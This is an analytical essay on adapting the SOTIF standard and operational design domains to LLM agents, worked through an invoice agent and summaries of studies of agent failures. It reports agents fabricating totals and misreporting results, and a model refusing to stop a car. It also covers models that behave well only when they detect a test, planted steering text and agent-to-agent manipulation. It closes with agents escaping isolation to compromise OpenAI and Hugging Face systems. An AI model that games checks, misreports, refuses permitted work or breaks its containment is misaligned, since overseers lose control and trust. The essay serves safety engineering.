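A triggering condition is the specific condition in a scenario that sets off the system's hazardous reaction. In ISO's example, an automatic emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes hard. The insufficiency is the system's poor accuracy in telling signs from vehicles, and the triggering condition is whatever made it misread this particular sign. A car that never encounters such a sign could have the insufficiency for years without hurting anyone.

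Misuse means using the system in a way its maker did not intend. Direct misuse can trigger hazardous behaviour, as when a driver switches on a highway function in a town and the car does not react to a stop sign. Indirect misuse makes hazardous behaviour harder to control or its consequences worse, as when a driver who should be supervising falls asleep. A clerk who forwards staff expense claims to the invoice mailbox would be misusing the invoice agent directly, and one who approves the payment schedule without reading it would be misusing it indirectly. Both mistakes are foreseeable, so the company would have to design for them.

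These definitions make premise 2 suspiciously easy to satisfy. A shortcoming counts as a functional insufficiency only if it can contribute to hazardous behaviour or leave foreseeable misuse unchecked. Until analysts establish this, ISO calls it a "potential" functional insufficiency. An engineer could therefore apply the term to almost any harm that a fault-free system does. The term explains the harm only if the engineer can describe the shortcoming without mentioning the harm, and can use that description to predict when the harm will recur or to choose a remedy.

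### From scenario to harm

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) analyses a function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable highways. The function should engage only if perception software finds that the lane markings and the shape of the road are both good enough. Suppose the software's training images included few roadworks, and the car reaches a stretch where a crew has painted temporary lines over the old ones. The roadworks are the triggering condition. They activate the insufficiency in the perception software, which wrongly classes the road as suitable. ISO calls such a wrong result from one element of the system an output insufficiency.

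The error becomes hazardous behaviour when the function engages and the driver lets go of the wheel. The hazard is that the car may leave its lane. On a straight, empty road, the driver might never notice. If the lane bends around a barrier, the car is in a hazardous event, and it hits the barrier if the driver cannot take the wheel in time. ISO treats the barrier and the driver's slow reaction as contributing factors, not as the source of the harm. This distinction would be useful for agents because it would keep developers from blaming a wrong payment on the clerk who failed to catch it.

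Abbaspour and colleagues, at the chip company Qualcomm, also analysed the same function under ISO 26262. They rated unintended activation "quality management", which is below the lowest integrity level, A, because the driver remains responsible for the car. Their SOTIF analysis nevertheless found a hazard that could cause severe injuries. In the invoice agent, the program that converts PDF files to text might similarly seem too simple to need a safety analysis. But accountants often write negative amounts in brackets, and if the program drops the brackets, a $900 credit becomes a $900 bill.

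This example also fits the sense-plan-act model, which ISO 21448 uses to divide a driving system into perceiving the surroundings, choosing a manoeuvre and carrying it out. The standard has separate clauses on verifying sensing, planning and actuation, followed by one on the integrated system. A car that overlooks a cyclist has a sensing problem, one that detects the cyclist but plans to pass too closely has a planning problem, and one whose brakes cannot deliver the planned deceleration on gravel has an actuation problem.

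For the invoice agent, sensing means reading the mail, planning means choosing the next step, and acting means calling a tool. The supplier's bracketed credit note is the triggering condition, and the amount without its brackets is the output insufficiency. The model matches the $900 to an open order for the same amount and chooses to pay. The payment system executes the request correctly. Unless the clerk notices within two working days, the company pays $900 instead of deducting it from its next bill, which leaves it $1,800 worse off.

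The division between reading and planning is less clear in an agent because the same language model often does both. A tester who sees only the final payment can't tell whether the model misread the amount or read it correctly and chose the wrong action. The developer can separate reading from planning by having the model fill in a form with the supplier, amount and order number, and leaving the decision to an ordinary program. The general office agent can't use a fixed form, since the relevant facts differ with every task.

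### What studies of agent failures have found

The most detailed evidence on how agents fail comes from people reading traces, the records of agents' runs. For *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, Roig (2025) read 900 traces by hand. They came from three models, Granite 4 Small, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.1, each run 30 times on each of ten office-like tasks, such as creating folders, extracting lines from a text file and answering questions from spreadsheets and databases. Each agent had 29 tools and at most 20 rounds, with one tool call per round. Roig noted failure patterns while reading, rather than starting from a fixed list, and checked whether they recurred in the other models.

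The failures followed four patterns. Models acted on guesses, for example inventing database column names instead of looking them up. They were too helpful, replacing a company missing from the database with one of a similar name. They used irrelevant data. DeepSeek V3.1 failed 10 of 30 runs on one task because it multiplied order amounts by a price from a table it did not need. Finally, under strain, models made malformed tool requests or repeated themselves endlessly. Roig found that a model's ability to recover from errors predicted its success better than its accuracy on the first attempt.

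Better instructions reduced some of these weaknesses. When a version of one database task told the agent to look up the table structure first, Granite 4 Small's successes rose from 13 in 30 to 30 in 30. The failure rates are a poor guide to current agents, because the models date from 2025 and ran without their reasoning modes. The failure patterns are more useful, since they give engineers specific weaknesses to look for. Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, the company whose benchmark supplied the tasks.

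Most of these failures are insufficiencies rather than malfunctions. Even a tool request with a missing bracket came from a model that was running as built and wrote valid requests in most other runs. But agents also crash. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that work through a command line. Of the 5,040 planned runs, 1,197 ended abnormally or never finished, mainly because of problems with the infrastructure and the test software. The team excluded these runs and, after further filtering, analysed 1,794 complete ones, of which 1,184 had failed. An agent standard would therefore also need some equivalent of ISO 26262, especially for an agent that might crash halfway through a batch of payments.

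Still, a company is more likely to notice a crash than a finished job with a wrong result. *Are Tools All We Need?* (2026) distinguishes tool-execution errors, in which a tool call fails or returns invalid output, from "integration failures", in which the tool's final output is correct but the agent's answer is wrong. The paper also separates the visible symptom of a failure from the point where performance first deteriorated, much as SOTIF separates hazardous behaviour from the insufficiency behind it.

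Two other classifications add failures that matter for payments. *Complete Cyclic Subtask Graphs for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that retrieves the right evidence but bases its next action on the wrong part of it. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) includes premature termination, in which an agent stops before finishing the task. The table applies these findings to the invoice agent.

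| Insufficiency | Triggering condition | Hazardous action | Harm | Design change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance: the model guesses what a number means | A supplier's new layout prints customer number 4471 where the total used to be | The agent schedules $4,471 for a bill of $447.10 | An overpayment of about $4,000 | An ordinary program compares the amount with the purchase order |
| Specification: no rule covers an invoice without an order | Harlow Fittings sends a bill but has no open order, while Harlow Fixings has one | The agent matches the bill to the Fixings order and pays Fixings | The wrong company gets the money, and a genuine order looks settled | The program requires an exact supplier number and sends all other invoices to a clerk |
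| Performance: irrelevant text affects the result | The supplier attaches a statement that lists last month's paid bills | The agent pays the total on the statement | The company pays some bills twice | The model receives only the invoice, and a program checks for bills already paid |
| Performance: the model invents a figure when a calculation fails | An invoice has 300 lines, and the agent's code for adding them up does not run | The agent enters a plausible total | An overpayment or underpayment that looks normal | A failed calculation puts the invoice on hold |
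| Performance: the action rests on the wrong part of the evidence | One email contains both an invoice and a credit note | The agent opens both but pays the full invoice | The company loses the credit | A program deducts open credits before payment |
| Specification: nothing defines when a batch is complete | 430 invoices arrive on a day when the agent's limit is 400 | The agent reports the batch as finished | 30 suppliers receive late payments | A separate count compares invoices received with invoices handled |

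The confusion over the customer number is adapted from runin which Roig's models filtered orders by ID number when the question was about order value. His traces also include cases like the similar supplier, the distracting statement and the invented total. The concept is useful for the invoice agent because, for each row, an engineer can describe the shortcoming before anyone loses money, reproduce the triggering condition in a test and see whether the design change works.

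A table for the general office agent could reuse many of the weaknesses in the first column, since a model that guesses instead of checking will do so in any task. But the guess might be about a flight date, a customer's address or the folder a command is about to delete, so the developer could list the weaknesses and still not know most of their triggering conditions and harms.

### Four hard cases

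Suppose the company tells the invoice agent to pay invoices that "match" their purchase orders, and a bill arrives for $1,020 against an order for $1,000, the difference being freight. The instruction doesn't define a match precisely enough to settle whether to pay. This is an insufficiency of specification in ISO's sense, and the company can correct it by setting a tolerance. The general office agent is a harder case, because a user might type "remove the old contracts", which could mean archive or delete them. The incomplete specification is then a sentence the user has just typed. The developer had no chance to correct it, and calling it an insufficiency only renames the ambiguity.

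The developer could add a rule for unclear instructions to the agent's specification, for instance that it must ask before deleting anything. This works well for deletion, because an ordinary program can recognise a delete command, but less well when the action looks routine and only the model could notice the ambiguity. In Roig's runs, models asked about the region "South" sometimes included "Southeast" and "Southwest", which were separate regions in the data. The interpretation was reasonable, so nothing prompted a check.

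The white text that the assessor planted in an invoice was an attack, and ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats. It does not count as misuse either, because misuse excludes the intention to cause harm. Yet the same weakness could cause a wrong payment without an attacker. A supplier's template might print "approved for payment" at the foot of every bill because the supplier's own manager has to approve each one before sending. If the agent takes this as the customer's approval, the footer is a triggering condition. The concept of insufficiency is therefore useful here, because one weakness explains both wrong payments, and not letting the model decide whether to pay prevents both.

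Identifying a functional insufficiency does not show how often it will cause harm. A manufacturer can estimate how often its cars will meet roadworks, but a fraudster looks for wording that will make an agent cause harm. Khlaaf distinguishes safety from security, the protection of a system against hostile surroundings, but accepts that analysts can treat a threat as a type of hazard. A standard for agents that treated threats as hazards would have to assume that someone will find the triggering condition, however rare it is in ordinary mail.

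**A success measure that misses the purpose.** Suppose the company judges the invoice agent by the share of invoices it closes within a day without a clerk's help. The developer adjusts the agent until the share rises from 92% to 99%, partly because it now approves doubtful invoices that it used to hold back, which defeats the purpose of checking invoices. One of Roig's traces shows a cruder version. When Llama 4 Maverick could not get its code to work, it made up a total of 100 customers with an average age of 35.5, described the figures as hypothetical and began writing them into the results file. A test that checked only whether the file had the right fields would have accepted them.

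One could call the measure an insufficiency of specification. Engineers can often find such an omission beforehand if they write down what the measure is for, which answers the objection that any disappointing result can be blamed on an omission afterwards. ISO allows a scenario to include values as well as goals, such as putting pedestrians' safety above avoiding monetary damage. The company could likewise state that a needless query costs $5 of a clerk's time while a wrong payment can cost $5,000. The agent should then hold back a $5,000 invoice whenever the chance of error exceeds one in 1,000, but the measure of closed invoices does not account for this. Nobody writes down such values for each task of a general office agent, so people usually identify an insufficiency of specification only after a disappointing result.

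An agent can depart from an instruction that it has represented correctly. Roig describes runs in which an agent searched for a company, established that it was not in the database, often acknowledged that it was using a similar company instead, and reported that company's figures. This was partly due to a gap in the instructions. DeepSeek V3.1 succeeded in 53% of runs on the original task, and in 88% when told to inspect the database first and to answer zero if the company was missing. But the original task already ruled out substitution, because it asked for a particular company's sales. In a smaller example, Llama 4 Maverick had to give a total with its decimal point. It wrote 306765 in the file and then reported in its closing message that it had saved 306765.0.

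Calling such behaviour a performance insufficiency names it but explains little. ISO uses the term for limits on a system's technical capability, but the same models followed the same kind of instruction correctly in other runs. Roig suspects that training for helpfulness makes models substitute something plausible for a missing answer. If so, the explanation comes from research on training.

Under SOTIF, engineers don't need to know why a model departs from an instruction if testers can reproduce the conditions under which it does. For example, testers could remove companies from a database, count how often the model substitutes a different company, and add a program that rejects any answer about a company the user did not name. This approach fails for a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test, because the condition that triggers the departure is then missing from every test the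 model recognizes.

### Why meeting the intent is not enough

The last two cases are also alignment problems, since the agent does not do what people want from it. But Khlaaf argues that doing exactly what its designer intended is not enough to make an agent safe, because system requirements differ from safety requirements. A system requirement describes what the people behind a system want it to do, while a safety requirement limits the harm the system may do to others, including harm that results from doing what was intended. She regards value alignment as a system requirement because people's intentions and needs are subjective.

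In her example, the system requirement is that an automated car must be in the correct lane for an approaching turn. A car could meet this requirement by cutting in front of a motorcyclist. The safety requirement is that the car must not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force another road user travelling at a legal speed to accelerate, brake or corner at more than two metres per second squared. That limit comes from asking who might get hurt when the car changes lanes, and could not be derived from the system requirement.

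The invoice agent's designer might similarly intend it to pay every matched invoice by its due date. An agent that did this perfectly would still pay a fraudster who had persuaded a clerk to change a supplier's bank details. A safety requirement could forbid payments to an account whose details have changed in the past ten days until someone has telephoned the supplier. SOTIF is compatible with Khlaaf's argument because an insufficiency of specification can lie in the intended function itself.

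An alignment researcher could object that human values include not harming bystanders, so a fully aligned system would not cut off the motorcyclist. Khlaaf replies that even a system with good intentions needs a risk assessment, because complex systems cause harms that their designers did not foresee. That seems right, but alignment still matters to safety. An agent that replaces a missing supplier with a similar one can do harm because it departs from its instructions. A safety case should therefore include evidence of alignment as well as evidence about the harm an obedient agent could do.

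### A language model in control of a car

*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, the 2026 appraisal from York and Jaguar Land Rover, attempts to cover both subjects in one argument. The researchers tested Talk2Drive, an open-source system for controlling a car by voice. Speech-recognition software transcribes the driver's words, a language model selects a command script, and the script operates the vehicle. The researchers compared GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Claude Opus 4.5. They gave each model 30 commands, ten each for highways, intersections and parking, spoken into a laptop microphone rather than in a moving car.

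Delay was the clearest problem. The average time from speech to command was 1.8 seconds for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 3.1 for GPT-5.2 and 3.7 for Claude Opus 4.5. A car travelling at 110 km/h covers 56 metres in 1.8 seconds. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, which works through intermediate reasoning before it answers, once took 105 seconds, long enough for the car to travel more than three kilometres. SOTIF covers such delay as a performance insufficiency without adaptation.

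The choice of command is harder to assess. The researchers compared the models with a simple set of keyword rules, and agreement ranged from 17 of 30 commands for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 21 for GPT-5.2. They warn that agreement does not mean correctness. When the driver said "Please speed up", the rules and all four models selected a change to the left lane. Individual errors are more informative than the agreement counts. In one run, the speech program returned no text for "Slow down and move to the right lane", and Claude Opus 4.5 selected a change to the left. When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo refused to help.

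*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* treats the refusal as a failure of alignment. Developers train models to decline some requests, which is often sensible in a chat window, but refusing to stop a car is dangerous. The car company did not choose that training and has little access to it, so it can mostly just select another model, test it in the car and put safeguards around it.

The researchers set out these remedies in a safety argument. Its top claim covers the whole feature in a defined setting, and the argument then concentrates on delayed steering, with one branch for misalignment and another for delay. The misalignment branch relies on model selection, evaluation and safeguards, and the delay branch on computing hardware, model selection and continuous testing. Neither branch is complete, because the models made too many errors for the evaluation to support the claim, most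 were too slow, and it is unclear how a monitor would recognise an unsafe command in time.

The researchers acknowledge that thirty commands can show that these failures can happen, but not how often. Newer models have since replaced all four. Delay would hardly matter to the invoice agent, which has two working days before the money leaves. The empty transcript is more relevant, because if the PDF converter returned a blank page, the agent might take the amount from the email's subject line and carry on. The developer can prevent this by rejecting empty input, which is the kind of measure a SOTIF analysis should produce.

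### Harmful sequences of errors

SOTIF's causal model also lacks a good way to specify which sequences of errors are harmful, and this weakness matters more for agents than for cars. For example, two pedestrian detectors might each process 30 images a second and miss a pedestrian in 60 out of 6,000 images, a false negative rate of 1%. The first misses single images scattered over more than three minutes, and the car can make up for each miss by braking slightly harder. The second misses 60 images in a row. At 50 km/h, the car travels 28 metres in those two seconds and may hit the pedestrian.

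Under ISO's definitions, several triggering conditions can build up gradually, and errors in several elements can combine. But the definitions include no terms for how long an error lasts, how often it recurs or the order in which errors occur. Engineers have to add these terms before they can write a requirement such as "the detector must not lose a pedestrian for more than 0.3 seconds while the car is approaching".

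An agent's errors are even less likely to cancel out, because each step builds on the ones before it. Zhao and colleagues marked three points in every failed run: the error that decided the outcome, the step after which the agent never got back on course (though it might still have been able to), and the first visible sign of trouble. A language model drafted the annotations, and two people checked each one. Half of the failed runs had reached the first point by step 7, the second by about step 12, and the third by about step 16. The step numbers will differ for newer models and other tasks, but a check at the end of a run would often have come too late.

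An agent's chance of recovering from an error can matter as much as its error rate. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps, each with an independent 1% chance of a serious error. About 18% of its runs will fail if it never corrects itself, but only about 2% will if it corrects nine in ten errors before they do damage. These two agents would look the same in a safety case that gave only the 1% error rate.

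For the invoice agent, the company can specify the harmful sequence. If the agent confuses Harlow Fittings with Harlow Fixings at the second step, it may carry out every later step correctly, but for the wrong supplier. The requirement is that no such mismatch remains at payment, and an ordinary program can enforce this by comparing supplier numbers as soon as the agent has chosen an order. Zhao and colleagues distinguish failures visible in an agent's behaviour, which a monitor could catch without knowing the task, from failures recognisable only against the task's requirements. The Harlow confusion is of the second kind, but the company has those requirements on file in the purchase order.

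Premise 2 therefore holds for the invoice agent if the standard adds attackers and sequences of errors to SOTIF's model. The general office agent also does harm through insufficiencies, but its developer can specify far fewer of the harmful sequences in advance. Its requirements come from whatever the user has just typed, and a mistaken assumption at step 7 might concern a flight, a contract or a web server.

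## The operational design domain and the agent's environment

A vehicle manufacturer keeps the number of triggering conditions manageable by limiting where and when the vehicle drives. These stated limits are the vehicle's operational design domain (ODD). *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (Felske, Redenius et al., 2025) takes the concept from SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation. Under that standard, an ODD covers weather, geography and time of day, as well as road and traffic features that must be present or absent. Premise 3 requires comparable stated limits for a software agent, and a way to detect when the agent is working outside them.

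### Writing the domain for a vehicle

The operator of a driverless taxi might limit it to mapped streets within ten kilometres of the central station, at up to 50 km/h, between sunrise and sunset, in rain of up to 5 mm an hour and never on snow. The car can measure each of these conditions. It compares its position with the map, reads the clock and its own speed, and estimates the rain from a sensor on the windscreen. A monitoring program checks the values against the limits several times a second. When a value gets too close to its limit, the car slows down, turns back or, if necessary, enters a minimal risk condition.

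Separate limits on each parameter are rarely enough to define an ODD. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) distinguish an ODD's parameters and their ranges from the relations among the parameters. Suppose engineers have shown that the taxi is safe at 50 km/h on a dry road, but only at 30 km/h in the heaviest permitted rain. Separate limits would allow 50 km/h in heavy rain, which nobody has approved. The ODD needs a rule that links speed to rain, such as speed ≤ 50 − 4 × rain (speed in km/h, rain in mm/h). Christensen and colleagues consider such relations almost impossible to define in advance when they depend on something as complex as the weather.

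They propose deriving the ODD from recorded data instead. Each recorded condition that belongs in the domain gets an affinity function, which equals 1 at that condition and falls towards 0 with distance from it. For a new condition x, the method combines the affinities to all n records:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − αₙ(x))

If two records give affinities of 0.5 and 0.4 and the rest are too far away to matter, the result is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. The condition counts as inside the domain if the result exceeds a threshold, say 0.6. The method also shrinks the functions until every condition known to lie outside the domain scores well below the threshold. The method works for rain and speed because a small difference in the numbers usually means a small difference on the road.

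Whoever writes an ODD also has to decide how to treat conditions it does not list, such as hail. Felske and colleagues adopt two terms from OpenODD, an industry format for writing ODDs. A restrictive ODD excludes any condition it does not list, and a permissive ODD includes it. Their own rule excludes any attribute the ODD does not mention but includes all varieties of those it does. An ODD that lists tractors, for example, covers tractors of every size and colour unless someone adds a limit.

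An ODD only approximates the conditions a vehicle will meet, however carefully engineers write it. Conditions it omits are harder to handle than heavier rain than expected, which the monitor can measure because rain is on the list. If the ODD doesn't include road grip, for example, a taxi can slide on wet leaves on a cobbled hill while every listed value is within its limits, and the monitor will report no problem.

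### A field that changes as the machine works

The dynamic driving task barely changes the road, but farm machines change the ground they drive over, so Felske and colleagues, from the machinery maker Claas and two German universities, add the work to the ODD. They describe each change by a starting state, a triggering condition and an end state. For instance, when a cultivator passes, a stubble field becomes a cultivated field, and when a cutter bar reaches a crop, the crop's height falls from 70 cm to 20 cm.

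An invoice agent also changes the conditions it works in. A purchase order is open until the agent schedules the payment. After that, the order is settled, and a second copy of the invoice is a duplicate. The company can record this change in the same three parts, and a program can check the state of the order before each payment.

Felske and colleagues test a draft ODD by inventing scenarios and checking whether the machine should be able to handle them. In their example, an autonomous tractor may at first cultivate any stubble field in Europe, day or night, as long as there is no rain, snow or hail. They then imagine a hillside in the Austrian Alps, a walker on a snow-covered field and dense fog in Denmark. After two rounds, the ODD covers only one model of tractor with one implement, on German fields with slopes of up to 10% and no snow or frozen ground.

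In another scenario, a very tall person stands at the edge of the field, half hidden by crop residue. The imagined software could mistake such a person for a tree, so the ODD excludes people two metres tall or more. But the exclusion doesn't keep tall people out of the field, and software that mistakes a person for a tree can't detect that it has left its domain. The farmer would need a fence, or a second sensor that doesn't make the same mistake. An agent's ODD has the same problem if it excludes misleading emails and the model that has to recognise those emails is the one they mislead.

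### Extending the domain to AI

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency already applies the ODD concept to any AI-based system, as Christensen and colleagues report. *Autonomous Systems on a Leash*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer, defines the ODD almost as broadly and describes a trade-off between the openness of an environment and the level of automation. A metro train can run without a driver because its track is closed to everyone else, while an open environment usually allows only lower levels of automation. Driverless taxis now carry passengers on some public roads, so the trade-off is less strict than Fraunhofer's examples suggest, but operators still choose the cities and streets where the taxis run.

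Scientific instruments are an example closer to software. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (Le Houx, 2026) proposes ODDs for AI systems that decide what to measure at large facilities such as X-ray sources. The system returns control to a person if the incoming data fall outside the range where its model is confident, or if its calculations take too long. For example, a crack that grows by one micrometre a second takes 100 milliseconds to grow by 100 nanometres, so to follow it at that resolution, Le Houx allows the system ten milliseconds. An agent's developer could use similar internal signals, but confidence is a poor one against an attacker, because the invoice agent could be entirely confident about the assessor's hidden white text.

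Khlaaf's 2023 proposal is the most general, with five categories for the ODD of any AI system. The first is the application, such as finance or health. The second is users and other people involved, including those whose data the system handles and those who are supposed to correct the system. The third, which Khlaaf calls the vector, is the part of the system through which harm can arise, such as its training data, inputs or interface. The last two are protected characteristics, such as disability or language, and assets, such as money and computing equipment.

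Assessors use these categories as columns in a table of hazards and have to consider each one even if they see no risk there. In one of Khlaaf's entries, a skin-cancer classifier misses tumours on darker skin because its training data contained too few examples. For the invoice agent, the column for protected characteristics might prompt an assessor to check whether the agent holds back more bills from suppliers who write imperfect English, which a list of ways to lose money would probably not have included.

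Khlaaf requires a separate risk assessment for every application and supports this with an analogy to aircraft type certification. Aviation authorities certify a particular design against particular airworthiness requirements, not flying machines in general. By the same reasoning, no one should certify a language model for every conceivable task. Someone could certify the invoice agent, but the general office agent would need a separate assessment for each kind of task.

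The five categories help assessors find hazards, but they don't define the domain's boundary. For example, "finance" describes where the invoice agent works but doesn't determine whether a particular email is inside its domain. To detect when the agent has left its domain, the company needs conditions that a program can test.

### A certified set of states and a bound on safety

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong et al., 2026) comes closer to such a test. It defines the ODD as a certified subset of the world states an agent could encounter. Each state has five aspects: the physical surroundings, what the sensors can perceive, the context (such as the time of day), the rules on who may authorise what, and social norms such as privacy. The first three follow existing vehicle practice. The last two were added for agents that work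 within institutions, where an action can be physically possible but forbidden.

The running example is a robot in a care home. A caregiver tells it to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before three o'clock and bring water if a resident needs it. Room 15 is closed for a clinical procedure, so it lies outside the ODD and the system blocks that visit. The corridor to Room 12 is badly lit but still within the ODD, provided the robot drives slowly.

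Bensalem and colleagues limit the robot's freedom even inside the ODD. They add an "autonomy envelope" that sets the level of autonomy, the permitted actions and tools, and the longest the system may run before a checkpoint. The envelope shrinks when conditions get worse. This idea transfers well to software. For example, an agent might run for 50 steps on its own in the company's files but only five on an unfamiliar website.

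The proposal uses three layers of checks because the relevant information becomes available at different times. A user layer checks the plan against the instruction and the rules before the robot observes anything. An operational layer then checks whether the actual conditions are within the ODD, and a functional layer monitors forces and distances while the robot moves. The plan to visit Room 15 could pass the first check and fail the second, because the robot detects the closed door only after the first check.

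If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the probabilities that each layer does its job, the probability that all three do has a simple lower bound:

P(safe) ≥ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2

Bensalem and colleagues use illustrative values of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, so in 100 runs the layers would fail 5, 10 and 8 times. In the worst case the failures never coincide, so 23 runs fail and 77 are safe, which gives the bound of 0.77. If the failures were independent, the probability of a safe run would be 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.92, or about 0.79. It could be higher, since a good first layer may remove plans that would have caused failures in later layers. The paper's more optimistic figures for this case give 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96, or about 0.86.

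A single weak layer limits the bound even when the other layers are strong. If the operational layer's figure fell to 0.75, the bound would drop to 0.62, and raising the other two layers to 0.99 each would bring it back only to 0.73.

The paper also offers a tighter lower bound that is actually an upper bound, because it adds the rates at which pairs of layers fail together but ignores the runs in which all three fail. With a rate of 2% for each pair, the formula gives 0.830, which is higher than the exact value of 0.826 that the paper calculates. A developer who relied on the formula for certification would overstate the system's safety.

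For the invoice agent, the finance director's limit allows fewer than one wrong approval in 1,000 invoices. To guarantee 0.999 with the simple bound, each of the three layers could fail only about once in 3,000 invoices. The bound would be too pessimistic here because it counts every layer failure as a system failure, even though the program that checks order numbers can catch a model's error. The robot's third layer also has no exact counterpart in an office. Sensors can measure how hard a robot grips a glass but not whether a reply to a customer is misleading. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that they cover only single agents and that nobody can yet estimate the probabilities reliably, partly because one language model may run in several layers and make them fail together.

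### A domain for the invoice agent

The company could write the invoice agent's ODD as a restrictive list, so that anything not on it goes to a clerk.

| Condition | Inside the domain | How the company detects a departure |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Matching invoices to purchase orders and scheduling payments | The agent has no tools for anything else |
| Source | Emails to the accounts mailbox with one PDF of up to ten pages | The mail server checks the address, file type and length |
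| Sender | Suppliers on the approved list | A program compares the sender's address and supplier number with the list |
| Language and currency | English and US dollars | A language detector and a currency check, with occasional errors |
| Amount | Up to $5,000 per payment | The payment system refuses larger amounts |
| Volume | Up to 400 invoices a day | A counter stops the agent and reports the remainder |
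| Access | Reading the mailbox and the orders, scheduling payments | The agent's login allows nothing more |
| Length of run | Up to 30 steps per invoice | A counter passes the invoice to a clerk |
| State of the order | Open and unpaid | The program checks the database just before scheduling |
| Supervision | A clerk reviews the schedule every working day | The payment system holds all payments until the clerk has signed off |
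| Content | The invoice is genuine and contains nothing meant to steer the agent | No reliable method |

Ordinary software can check every line except the last, although some checks prove less than the company would like. A criminal who has taken over the supplier's mailbox could send from the correct address, and the clerk may sign off without reading the schedule.

For most of these lines, the company is better off than the taxi operator. A taxi's sensors have to estimate visibility in fog, and the operator can't control the fog. The payment system has an exact record of every amount and can refuse every payment of $5,001. Computer security has long had an equivalent of the restrictive ODD in the allow-list, which makes a system reject anything its administrator has not approved. The strongest argument for applying the ODD concept to software is that the company can build much of the agent's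 environment instead of only describing it.

*Agentic Problem Frames* (2026) develops this approach by designing a "workplace" for the agent. One part supplies facts, manuals and records of earlier work, a second contains the tools the agent uses to act, and a third covers verification and approval. These parts constrain the agent differently. Giving the invoice agent a payment manual makes an unauthorised payment less likely, but the model can still misapply the manual. Leaving out the browser makes browsing impossible as long as the surrounding software works. A safety case should therefore treat the missing browser as a boundary and the manual only as an influence on behaviour.

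The ODD fails at the content line. Christensen's method depends on a measure of distance between conditions, and Bensalem and colleagues point out that no suitable measure exists for the meanings that language models handle. "Please pay this invoice now" and "Please pay this invoice twice" differ by one word, while two differently worded reminders may request the same thing. The company also can't simply ask a language model whether a message belongs in the domain. Bensalem and colleagues cite a benchmark in which leading models failed to detect 12% of requests outside their domain, and 71% once someone disguised the requests. If four of the day's 400 messages fell outside the invoice agent's domain, a model with those error rates would miss about one every two days, or almost three a day if all four were disguised.

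The company can accept this gap as long as the ordinary checks on order, account and amount limit the effect of a deceptive message.

### A domain for the general office agent

The general office agent is what *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) calls a general-purpose agent, with broad tools and an open-ended set of tasks. Its developer could start with the same headings but would make little progress on some of them.

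| Condition | The developer's best attempt | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Whatever the user types | Everything |
| Source | Any web page, file or message the agent opens, except blocked sites | The content of every site nobody has blocked |
| Sender | Anyone who can write to the user or publish a page | The identity and intentions of most of them |
| Amount | $500 a day on the user's card | The cost of a signed contract or a deleted folder |
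| Access | The browser, the command line and five named accounts | What the agent does within the accounts, and the programs it installs |
| Length of run | 50 steps, then a pause | Nothing, though harm can occur at step 3 |
| State of the surroundings | A recent backup exists | Most of the other files, settings and services that a task may affect |
| Content | Nothing misleading | Everything |

The developer can fully specify the limit on steps, but only partly specify the limits on spending and accounts. These limits are still useful because they rule out some large losses whatever the user asks for. They correspond to the autonomy envelope in the proposal by Bensalem and colleagues. But that envelope is meant to operate inside a certified set of states, which the developer can't specify for this agent.

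Permissions don't help much with this because they apply to actions and not to what the actions mean. An agent that is allowed to send email from the user's account can thank a customer, but it can also accept a contract on terms the user has never read. The mail server handles both messages the same way. The developer could require approval for every outgoing message, but that would use up much of the labour the agent saves.

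The web is also a less stable environment than a city. Repainting every street in a city takes months, but the owner of a popular website can change its text in a second for every agent that reads it. A page that an assessor examined in the morning might contain instructions aimed at agents by the afternoon, still at the same address.

Other agents make an agent's environment harder to specify. Bensalem and colleagues describe attacks in which one agent corrupts another's reasoning even though no single message is openly malicious. A seller's agent could send the general office agent several true statements about past deliveries, selected to make the office agent conclude that a bill is overdue. A filter that checked each statement for falsehoods would find none. Cars also influence one another, but a driving system can respond to another car's position and speed without relying on information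 that car sends.

The general office agent can also change the conditions on which its ODD depends. A cultivator makes one known change to a field, so engineers can record the field's state before and after. An agent with a command line can install a program, turn off security updates, or schedule a job that runs after its session has ended. Any of these could be a sensible step in some task. But if the ODD assumes that the server receives security updates, an agent that turns them off has taken itself outside its ODD, and the developer would need a check on the server to detect this.

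### The agents that reached Hugging Face

All of this assumes that an agent at least stays within the technical limits its developer has set, which some of OpenAI's agents failed to do in July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on August 26, describes how several models got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet during internal tests of their cybersecurity skills. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems. The main model involved was an unreleased research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. OpenAI acknowledges that the models' actions conflicted with the goals of their assigned tasks.

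In vehicle-safety terms, the agents left their ODD. A taxi leaves its ODD when heavy rain arrives or it takes a wrong turn, but these agents left by finding and exploiting weaknesses in the boundary. Isolation is therefore less exact than the comparison with fog suggested, because the software that enforces it can have flaws that some agents can now find.

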